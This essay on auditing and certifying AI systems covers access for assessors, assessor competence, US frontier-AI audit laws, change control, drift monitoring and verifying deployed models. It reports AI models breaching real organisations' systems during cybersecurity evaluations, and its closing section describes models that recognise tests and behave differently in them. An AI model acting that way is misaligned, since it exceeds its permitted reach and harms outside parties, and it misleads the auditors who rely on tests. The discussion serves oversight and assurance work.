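Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need more than the ability to submit inputs and read outputs. They want auditors to have white-box access, and also to see the documents, data and development records around the model. Each kind of access supports different conclusions about the skin-lesion classifier:

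| Access | What the assessor can do | What the assessor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Documents only | Read test reports, procedures and complaints | Whether the maker chose suitable tests and its claims are consistent, if the records are true |
| Black-box | Submit photographs and read the scores | What share of melanomas the classifier flags in an independent sample, and that any attack that succeeds is a real weakness |
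| White-box | Follow gradients, run verification tools and retrain copies | A tighter upper limit on robust accuracy, and sometimes a proof for particular photographs |
| Training data and records | Compare training and test photographs and check the labels | Whether test patients also appeared in training, and which groups of patients are missing |

Too little access can lead to a wrong verdict. Suppose the 2018 network that Croce and Hein tested had to reach 50 per cent robust accuracy against attackers who know its internals. Their white-box attacks show that it fails, but a laboratory that ran only their black-box attack would have had no reason to fail it.

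White-box access cannot replace the other kinds, though. A laboratory that has only the weights will struggle to tell whether the maker trained the network on patients from the test set. The clinic mainly wants to know how many melanomas the app flags, and an assessor needs only black-box access and a good sample to measure that. How much access an assessor needs therefore depends on what the certificate is supposed to cover.

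*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) describes black-box testing as the current norm for outside evaluations of general-purpose models. The refund assistant's vendor may have only black-box access to the language model it buys, in which case it cannot give its assessor deeper access.

Annex VII of the AI Act gives a notified body full access to the training, validation and test data where its work requires this, if necessary through a remote connection. The body can see the model and its parameters only if it makes a reasoned request and all other reasonable ways of checking conformity have proved insufficient. Leaving the parameters until last is sensible for accuracy, which a body can measure without them. It is less suitable for adversarial robustness, because a clean black-box result does not show what a white-box attack would find. The body could give that reason in its request.

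Developers have good reasons to limit access. Anyone who copies the classifier's weights has most of the product and can prepare white-box attacks on it undisturbed. The training data consist of patients' photographs, which the developer must protect. If a developer gave its weights to ten laboratories, and each independently had a 1 per cent chance of leaking them in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be almost 10 per cent.

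A laboratory can attack a model without taking a copy away. The developer can run the laboratory's attack software on its own computers or let the laboratory's staff work on its premises. Either arrangement largely meets the objection that outside testing would expose trade secrets. That objection is weaker still for a classifier that runs on customers' phones, where a competitor might extract the network anyway.

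These precautions can make findings harder to defend. Under the new Illinois law, for example, developers may restrict auditors' note-taking and copying, so an auditor might have no evidence to show if the developer later disputed a finding. The two sides could avoid this by agreeing to keep the evidence under seal on the developer's premises, where another expert could examine it in a dispute.

### Whether the assessor is competent

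An independent assessor with full access can still choose a weak attack or draw the wrong sample. ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for test laboratories, requires a laboratory to employ competent staff, use suitable methods and evaluate its measurement uncertainty. A laboratory that declares a pass or fail must document how its decision accounts for that uncertainty. Because the standard applies to every kind of laboratory, a buyer needs to check which tests an accreditation covers. For example, accreditation for testing phone batteries doesn't show that a laboratory can test phone apps.

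ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems, but meeting those requirements does not show that an auditor can test a classifier.

Laboratories can check each other's work. If three of them run the classifier on the same 2,000 photographs, they should report the same sensitivity, and any difference points to a mistake in the procedure. If each laboratory collects its own photographs and the results differ by more than chance can explain, the laboratories have probably interpreted the application domain differently. A scheme owner would want to know this before letting makers choose which laboratory to use.

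An assessor needs to know about AI, security and the product's field, and few people know all three well. *Expected AI Expertise for External Assessors*, from a private assessment scheme, allows the required skills to be spread across a team. The British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in the UK's AI assurance market, which it values at about £1.01 billion in 2024. Third-party firms are a relatively small part of that market. The roadmap discusses skills, access to information and the quality of assurance as obstacles. The government that published it has since left office. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes existing work as fragmented and largely ad hoc.

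The EU's AI Office is developing a system for scoring outside evaluators of general-purpose models with systemic risk, the AI Act's category for models that could cause large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published on 21 October 2026, describes a workshop on the proposal with experts from 19 organisations. The AI Office wants evaluators to have domain expertise and evaluation skills, and to be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. The experts suggested clarifications, including on how to score financial and management independence, and the AI Office says its views may change. Independence and competence should each have a minimum score, because with only a single total, excellent technical skills could make up for heavy dependence on the provider.

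Laboratories that test AI agents also need to contain them. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). One model's malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software, ran on 15 systems. Anthropic later halted external cybersecurity evaluations. A laboratory would make a similar mistake on a smaller scale if it accidentally connected the refund assistant to a live payment account. Because a laboratory can be very good at finding weaknesses and still be unsafe, accreditation for such tests should require it to check before each test that the agent cannot reach outside systems, monitor the agent during the test and be able to stop it immediately.

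### An early trial of third-party assurance

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents a procedure for outside assessors and tries it out. The assessor interviews people in six roles, including the organisation's leaders, the system's developers, its users and the people it affects, and collects data, code and documents. The questions start with why the organisation wanted AI and end with monitoring. A grid describes four levels of maturity for each topic, from "Lagging" to "Industry-Leading", with separate grades for the process and its outcome.

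The assessor finally gives the whole system one of four grades, one of which means that the assessor did not get enough access to judge. Other schemes should adopt this grade, because it prevents a developer that withholds evidence from presenting the assessor's silence as approval.

The researchers applied the procedure to two systems, each in an organisation with more than 1,000 employees. They interviewed four people about a company's tool for tagging business documents and seven about a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. The company had already stopped using the tagging tool. One interviewee said the business had been eager to show that it was doing something with AI, and another described "building something that no one was asking for". An accuracy test would not have revealed this. A user of the housing tool wanted concrete information about the model's effects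 but had no way to get it.

The researchers also presented the procedure to six experts, most of whom found it comprehensive. Three thought errors could arise, for example because assessors differ in skill and judgement. One repeatedly called the procedure too high-level, and another thought it less applicable to general-purpose systems.

In the trials, Kim and colleagues did not collect either system's data, performance results or documentation, which is the evidence that matters most for testing a product. They therefore could not check what the interviewees told them against the system itself. Members of the research team applied the procedure, so the trials did not test whether other assessors would find it usable or give the same grades. The researchers describe their evidence as exploratory and call for longer studies that compare teams using the procedure with teams that don't.

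They also use "third party" loosely, for anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Under ISO/IEC 17000, another department of the same company would still be the first party. Two of the experts wanted an ongoing partnership in which the assessor helps the organisation improve. This could be very useful to the organisation, but the assessor would be close to consulting for it. The paper discloses that the accounting firm PwC, which sells assurance services, sponsored a university centre that helped fund the research.

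### New American rules for frontier developers

Several American laws and promises of 2026 concern developers of frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose models. Illinois's law, SB 315, goes furthest. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first in the country to require independent safety audits of such models. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must hire an auditor every year from 2028.

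The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other. The auditor must have relevant technical experience, receive all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, and disclose its methods and conflicts of interest. However, the audit rules do not limit how many years the same auditor can return or expressly ban it from selling other services to the developer, both of which Sarbanes-Oxley regulates.

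The audit also covers less than the phrase "safety audit" suggests. The developer writes its own framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous. The auditor examines whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which includes following that framework. The law does not require the auditor to test the model, so a developer with lenient thresholds could pass.

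The developer must publish the audit report but may remove trade secrets and information that could endanger security, as long as it describes and justifies what it removes. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the full version, so the state may be unable to check whether a deletion was justified. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster. For every company the audit rules cover, $1 million is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue.

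California chose a voluntary system, in which no developer has to hire an assessor. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, announced the signing of his bill, SB 813, in September. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations". These must manage conflicts of interest and be independent of the companies they assess in their operations and management, though they may charge those companies market rates. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending an organisation or ending its designation.

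An early draft of the bill, included in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have had courts presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person proved otherwise. This would have given developers a stronger reason to seek certificates voluntarily, especially lenient ones. Under the final law, an audit that follows one of the identified standards is relevant evidence in such a case but does not settle it.

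California's governor signed a second bill, AB 1405, on the same day. CIO Dive reports that it creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity. According to the bill summary on CalMatters, auditors may not seek or accept a job with a company while taking part in its audit. A 2025 draft on LegiPlex banned such jobs for 12 months after the audit. A waiting period offers better protection, because without one an auditor who hopes for a job could go easy on the company and apply the day after the audit ends.

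The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as premature. According to a hearing summary on Citizen Portal, its representative argued that a registry without clear standards for auditors would encourage audits of questionable quality. The objection has some force because a clinic might treat registration as proof of competence. But a registry can help develop standards if the state uses it to compare auditors' work and removes auditors who do poor work.

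On 29 September 2026, six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A company that broke its commitments would face bad publicity but no legal penalty under the accord.

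Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that outside evaluators should work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match it. Embedded evaluators could see problems while engineers are still discussing them, which is not possible with a yearly visit. But they would also work alongside the people they assess and might come to share their views. It would help to rotate the evaluators, have someone other than the company pay them, and give them the right to report to a regulator without the company's permission.

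The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American civil-liberties organisation, supports outside assessment in principle but doubts that it will work automatically. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says that outsiders could reduce conflicts of interest and bring more varied expertise, but that it remains very difficult to build evaluations that measure what assessors intend. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. It cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

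This adds a condition that the four premises leave out, because an independent, competent auditor with full access may still answer a question that doesn't matter to the people affected. CDT (2025) had earlier recommended that assessors disclose their methods, their assumptions and the version of the system they examined, which would at least let readers see which question the assessor had answered.

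### When developers should test their own systems

Developers know their systems better than any outside assessor. The classifier's engineers remember which phone cameras caused problems and can run white-box attacks every day without negotiating access. One expert told Kim and colleagues that they could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance, because internal teams often know the business and the system better. Outside assessors sometimes know more about a particular danger, however, and the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI developers, notes that they can supply specialised expertise and extra capacity.

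Waiting for an outside test can also do harm. Suppose an update would raise the share of melanomas the classifier flags from 90 to 95 per cent, and doctors photograph 2,000 melanomas a month with the app. If an outside test delays the update by a month, the app will miss about 100 melanomas that the new version would have flagged. Outside tests of six updates a year, at €80,000 each, would cost €480,000, which a small company might be unable to pay. With few qualified assessors, requiring outside assessment of every product could lead to long queues or superficial assessments.

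A scheme can keep most of these advantages by letting the maker run the tests and having a laboratory repeat some of them. The laboratory must choose these at random after the maker reports its results. Suppose a false report would earn the maker €200,000, and the laboratory checks one report in five and always detects a false one. Cheating would then lose money on average if the penalty exceeded €1 million. Repeat tests would also catch honest mistakes, which no penalty deters.

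For an ordinary shop's refund assistant, the vendor's own tests and a short trial by the shop may be enough if the payment code limits the damage. The classifier needs more outside testing because its mistakes can harm patients, and neither the patients nor the clinic can easily detect them. An outside laboratory should fully test the first version and any later version that the maker claims is substantially better. The maker can test smaller updates itself, subject to random checks.

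## Keeping a certificate valid when the system changes

If the maker of the skin-lesion classifier may test small updates itself, someone has to decide which updates count as small. The number of changed lines of code is a poor guide, because retraining can change every parameter without changing the code. Schweighofer and colleagues point out that a statistical performance test holds only for the parameters the assessor tested, so a retrained version has no test result of its own, even if it works better.

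A result can also go out of date when the model hasn't changed. Owotogbe and colleagues note that robustness evidence may stop representing a system when its data or operating conditions change. The refund assistant's results depend on the language model's weights, the vendor's standing instructions (the system prompt), the orders and policy documents it looks up, its tools, and the filters that block suspicious messages. They also depend on who writes to the shop, the refund policy and the tricks fraudsters know. The vendor can freeze its own instructions and code, but the supplier may control the weights, and nobody can keep customers' behavior from changing.

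### Four changes to the refund assistant

| Change | Earlier results that no longer hold | Earlier results that still hold |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier replaces the language model | Accuracy, attack success rate, how often stated reasons are the real ones, error rates of the judge that graded the replies | Tests of the payment code |
| The vendor edits the system prompt | Accuracy, attack success rate, how often stated reasons are the real ones | The supplier's tests of the model alone, tests of the payment code |
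| The vendor adds a tool that issues vouchers | Accuracy, attack success rate | Tests of the payment code, for refunds only |
| More customers write in Spanish | Average accuracy, and the attack success rate if all test attacks were in English | Separate results for each language, tests of the payment code |

A new language model can behave differently even if its score stays the same. Suppose the old and new models each decide 95 of 100 test requests correctly, but fail on different ones. Ten decisions have changed, five of them for the worse. The EU's Joint Research Centre discusses two ways to measure how far a modified general-purpose model has changed. One compares capabilities or individual answers directly, and the other uses indirect measures of how the model was altered. The system's vendor probably doesn't know what its model supplier altered, so it has to compare answers.

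An edit to the system prompt can create a new weakness even if it is easy to read and looks harmless. Suppose the vendor adds "Be generous to customers who have waited a long time for a reply". A fraudster can now claim to have waited for weeks. The old attack test may not have included that claim, because it offered no advantage under the old prompt. The automatic refund test costs at most about €600 in chats, so the vendor can rerun it after every edit instead of arguing about which edits matter.

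The old test doesn't cover the new voucher tool. It checks the payment records for forbidden refunds, so it would report no failures even if every fraudster received a €100 voucher. The shop needs a new requirement, new test cases and access to the voucher records.

A change in customers can lower a system's accuracy even when none of its files change. Suppose the assistant decides 96 per cent of English requests and 76 per cent of Spanish ones correctly. If the share of requests in Spanish rises from 5 to 20 per cent, average accuracy falls from 95 to 92 per cent, which breaches a contract that requires 94 per cent.

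### When a changed system counts as new

Under the AI Act, a high-risk system that undergoes a substantial modification is legally new and needs a new conformity assessment. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, explains that a change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alters the intended purpose. The paper is part of a series that Apple, Microsoft and others supported or commented on. Whoever makes a substantial modification becomes the provider, so a clinic that modified the classifier in this way would take over the maker's duties.

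When a changed product is reassessed, manufacturers don't have to repeat tests of aspects that the change doesn't affect, according to the European Commission's Blue Guide on product rules, which CERRE cites. If the maker of an app that checks photographs for melanoma adds a filter that rejects blurred ones, it needs new figures for missed melanomas but not a new review of how the app encrypts data. The maker can skip fewer tests after retraining the model, because retraining can affect the score of every photograph.

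It is unclear whether many ordinary updates meet the definition. CERRE's examples include a company that retrains its recruitment software on the latest year's applications, one that lowers its shortlist cut-off through the vendor's settings, and a vendor that replaces the underlying language model. Whether these changes count depends largely on whether they were foreseen in the first assessment. CERRE suggests that regulators publish lists of changes that do and do not count, perhaps with performance thresholds. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing its guidelines.

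The European Commission's *Recital 128* is worded more broadly than the definition. It covers any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a change of operating system. Read literally, it could apply to the classifier whenever its maker adapts the app to a new phone system. However, a recital only helps to interpret the law, and a short retest on the new system would be more proportionate than a full assessment.

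None of this applies to the refund assistant as long as it only handles refunds, because that use isn't high-risk, so the contract has to define which changes void the test results. If the shop reused the assistant to rank job applicants, the shop would become the provider of a high-risk system.

Assessing one system at a time can also miss how a change in one affects another. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses a program to estimate each patient's risks from surgery. A second vendor's program uses that estimate to set how readily it raises an alarm on the ward. The first vendor recalibrates its program, as the original assessment allowed, and its estimates for elderly patients improve. But the alarm program now receives scores that nobody validated it on, and it may miss patients who are getting worse. The alarm program's certificate should therefore name the version of the program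 that supplies its inputs.

### Agreeing on changes in advance

A maker can avoid these questions by freezing the model. Zanon Diaz, Brennan and Corcoran (2025), in *Navigating the EU AI Act*, describe this approach for software that inspects high-risk medical devices, such as pacemakers, during manufacture. The manufacturer validates the software before use and again after any change. For a high-risk inspection, it typically has to show with 95 per cent confidence that the software is right 99 per cent of the time. To show this for defects, the manufacturer needs to test the software on 299 defective parts, and the software must catch them all. Defective parts are scarce in a good factory, so manufacturers may have to make some artificially.

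Freezing a model also preserves its faults. If the skin-lesion classifier does badly with a new phone's camera, patients with that phone have to wait until the next validation for a fix. The AI Act gives makers another reason to avoid changes. As Zanon Diaz and colleagues note, a system already on the market when the high-risk duties begin has to meet them only if its design later changes significantly.

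Alternatively, the assessor can approve future changes together with the product, since the Act's definition exempts changes that the provider planned in the initial assessment. CERRE observes that providers can therefore choose strategically how broadly to define that assessment. A provider would benefit from a clause such as "we may retrain the model from time to time", which could exempt almost any change, so the assessor should insist on limits and tests.

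The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already approves some changes to medical devices in advance. In 2022 Congress gave it explicit power to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make these changes without a new application if it follows the plan.

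A plan for the skin-lesion classifier might allow the maker to retrain it once a year with photographs from new phones. Before each release, a laboratory would test the new version on fresh photographs. To pass, it would have to flag at least 95 per cent of melanomas on light skin, at least 95 per cent on dark skin, and no more than 20 per cent of harmless moles. If it failed, clinics would keep the old version. The plan would not cover a version that also diagnosed rashes, because that would be a new purpose.

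These limits should be fixed rather than relative to the previous version. If the plan instead allowed each update to lower the share of melanomas flagged by up to one percentage point, five updates could take it from 97 to 92 per cent.

### Detecting a change in the inputs

A change plan does not help if the inputs change and nobody notices. Where correct answers come too late or cost too much to keep measuring accuracy, Schweighofer and colleagues recommend monitoring the inputs for drift, meaning a change in the population they come from. They give a mathematical reason why this is useful:

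> |error before − error after| ≤ d(p, q)

Here p and q are the old and new populations of inputs, and d is the total variation distance, the largest difference between any group of inputs' share of p and its share of q. When the Spanish share rises from 5 to 20 per cent and nothing else changes, d is 15 percentage points. Accuracy can therefore fall by at most 15 points, and in the example it falls by 3. A small distance means that accuracy cannot have fallen much, but a large one does not prove that the system has got worse.

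The formula assumes that the correct answer to each input stays the same. If the shop shortens its refund period from 30 to 14 days, customers may still send the same messages, in which case d is zero. An assistant that still applies the old policy will make many mistakes, and no monitor of the inputs can detect them.

In practice, the operator has only samples of the two populations and compares them with a two-sample test. The test calculates how likely a difference at least this large would be if both samples came from the same population. For categories such as language, the operator can use a chi-square test. For a single number such as message length, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. If 60 per cent of last year's messages have at most 40 words but only 45 per cent of this month's do, the gap at 40 words is 15 percentage points.

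Whole messages and photographs are too complex for these tests, so Schweighofer and colleagues first use a neural network to turn each input into a shorter list of numbers. They then either test each number separately with the Bonferroni correction or compare all the numbers at once by measuring how similar inputs are within and between the two samples. For the second method, a program shuffles the inputs between the samples many times to see how often chance alone produces as large a difference.

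Statistical significance depends on both the sample size and the size of the shift. If the share of a shop's messages that are in Spanish rises from 5.0 to 5.3 per cent between two samples of 100,000, the p-value is about 0.002, although the change hardly affects the shop. If the share doubles from 5 to 10 per cent between two samples of 200, the p-value is about 0.06, so a monitor using a 5 per cent significance level would not flag the change.

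A shift is harmless if the system still meets its minimum requirements. If an assistant decides 96 per cent of requests correctly in both languages, a change in the mix of languages doesn't lower its accuracy. Schweighofer and colleagues distinguish harmless shifts from harmful ones by combining the drift test with a check of performance on recent inputs whose correct answers are known. After an alarm, the shop's staff could review a few hundred recent Spanish chats, which is much less work than reviewing every chat all year.

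Frequent monitoring also produces false alarms. Suppose the program runs every week and uses the Bonferroni correction to keep the risk of a false alarm at 5 per cent in each run. Even if nothing changes, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93 per cent. A stricter level would reduce this chance but make real shifts take longer to detect. Because false alarms are so likely, an alarm should trigger a performance check rather than suspend the certificate automatically.

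### Testing one update after another

When a maker retrains its classifier to cope with drift, the new version may do better on new inputs but worse on old ones, which Schweighofer and colleagues call catastrophic forgetting. This is one reason to repeat the performance tests after retraining. But each repetition gives an inadequate version another chance to pass by luck, as repeated applications for a first certificate do.

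Schweighofer and colleagues propose two ways to keep the total risk at 5 per cent. In fixed sequence testing, the laboratory tests versions in order of release, each at the full 5 per cent level. Once one version fails, no later version can pass, so makers of good products can easily be refused. In the earlier example, a system with a true accuracy of 94 per cent had a 58 per cent chance of passing a 200-sample test with a minimum of 90 per cent. The chance of five such versions all passing is only about 7 per cent.

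The fallback procedure divides the 5 per cent among the planned versions. If a version passes, its allowance carries over to the next one; otherwise the allowance is lost. The table shows an example with five versions, equal shares and the same 90 per cent minimum.

| Version | Level of the test | Correct answers needed out of 200 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 190 | Pass |
| 2 | 2% | 189 | Pass |
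| 3 | 3% | 189 | Fail |
| 4 | 1% | 190 | Pass |
| 5 | 2% | 189 | Pass |

Version 4 can still pass after version 3 has failed, but the test is slightly stricter. The maker must choose each version's share of the risk in advance, and the shares must add up to 5 per cent. If it doesn't know how many updates it will release, it could give each version half the share of the one before, but the eighth would then get only 0.02 per cent. A certification scheme could instead allow a new 5 per cent for each certificate period, which would be more practical but would let the risk build up over time. Each test also needs fresh data.

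### Is the tested model the one in use?

A certificate for one version of a system is of little use if the vendor runs a different one. For every file it tests, a laboratory can compute a hash, a short string of characters that in practice changes if anyone alters even one parameter. The laboratory signs the list of hashes with a secret cryptographic key so that anyone can check that the list came from the laboratory.

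Hashing the certified files is easy, but it identifies only those files, not the service that customers use. The vendor could keep the certified files on one server and answer customers from another. If the language model belongs to a supplier, the vendor may have no file to hash, only a version name that it cannot check. The order database changes with every order, so a certificate can specify how the assistant searches it but not what it contains.

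Trusted hardware can provide better evidence. Some processors isolate a program from the rest of the computer, measure the software they load and sign the result with a key built into the chip. An outsider can then compare the measurement with that of the tested version without trusting the computer's owner. SFAIR, the tool that lets regulators re-examine deployed systems, uses AMD's version of this technology. One protected area holds the testing program and a copy of the approved system, and another, on the computer that runs the deployed system, holds a monitoring program.

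Elahi and colleagues reported in 2025 that SFAIR took 0.8 per cent longer on average with the protection than without it, based on 500 runs of each. However, they tested a program that recognises gender from faces, and only the testing program and the monitor ran in protected areas, not the deployed system. The figure therefore does not show how much trusted hardware would slow down a large language model.

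SFAIR's monitor compares file dates and software versions with those recorded at registration. It raised an alarm every time the researchers replaced the model or changed the hosting software's version. File dates are weaker evidence than hashes, because someone who controls the computer may be able to reset them. SFAIR also gives the approved and deployed copies the same 100 inputs and compares their confidence scores. This works for a classifier with fixed parameters, but the refund assistant's answers vary even when nobody has changed it. The researchers also acknowledge that keeping a copy of a very large model for comparison is hard. A regulator could store the approved copy's old results instead, but a system might learn to replay them.

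In one experiment, the researchers retrained the face program, and its average score rose from about 80 to 90. SFAIR flagged the change, which a regulator checking only for declines would have missed. Some of the improvement may not be real, because the added training pictures came from the same public collection as the test pictures.

A cryptographic proof can tie a single answer to a particular model. The vendor first publishes a commitment, which fixes the weights without revealing them, and then proves that those weights produced a given output from a given input. The 2024 zkLLM paper reports that its system could prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter language model in under 15 minutes. Newer methods may be faster. At 15 minutes per chat, proving all 29,900 chats in the weekly refund test would keep one machine busy for about 311 days.

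Random checks are more practical. If the vendor secretly used a cheaper model for one chat in ten, a laboratory that demanded proofs for 30 randomly chosen chats would catch it 96 per cent of the time. The proofs would take 7.5 hours. The vendor would have to record every chat before learning which ones the laboratory had chosen.

Even perfect proof that the certified model is the one running does not make up for a poor test. If the laboratory's attacks were weak, the vendor could prove that the certified model had answered every customer, and fraudsters could still have emptied an account. Trusted hardware also has weaknesses. Elahi and colleagues exclude sophisticated physical attacks, hardware supply-chain tampering and attacks that infer secrets from signals such as timing.

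### When a model recognises a test

Some AI models can detect tests and behave differently in them than in real use. A certificate based on tests alone may therefore cover only how the model behaves when it detects a test. Hashes and proofs can't reveal the difference, because the same weights produce both behaviours. More tests of the same kind won't reveal it either.

The certification body therefore needs evidence from real use. Suppose the assistant wrongly grants 1 per cent of late refund requests in tests but 6 per cent of real ones, according to the shop's logs. Real customers may write more persuasive messages. To check this, the laboratory can remove personal details from the real chats and replay them several times in the test environment, with the same settings. If the assistant refuses most of the requests it granted before, the wording of the messages is probably not the reason.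 The laboratory then has to look for other differences between the two environments, including signs that would let the model recognise a test.

For the most harmful errors, the certificate should depend on safeguards that work no matter how the model behaves, such as payment code that checks the order date itself.
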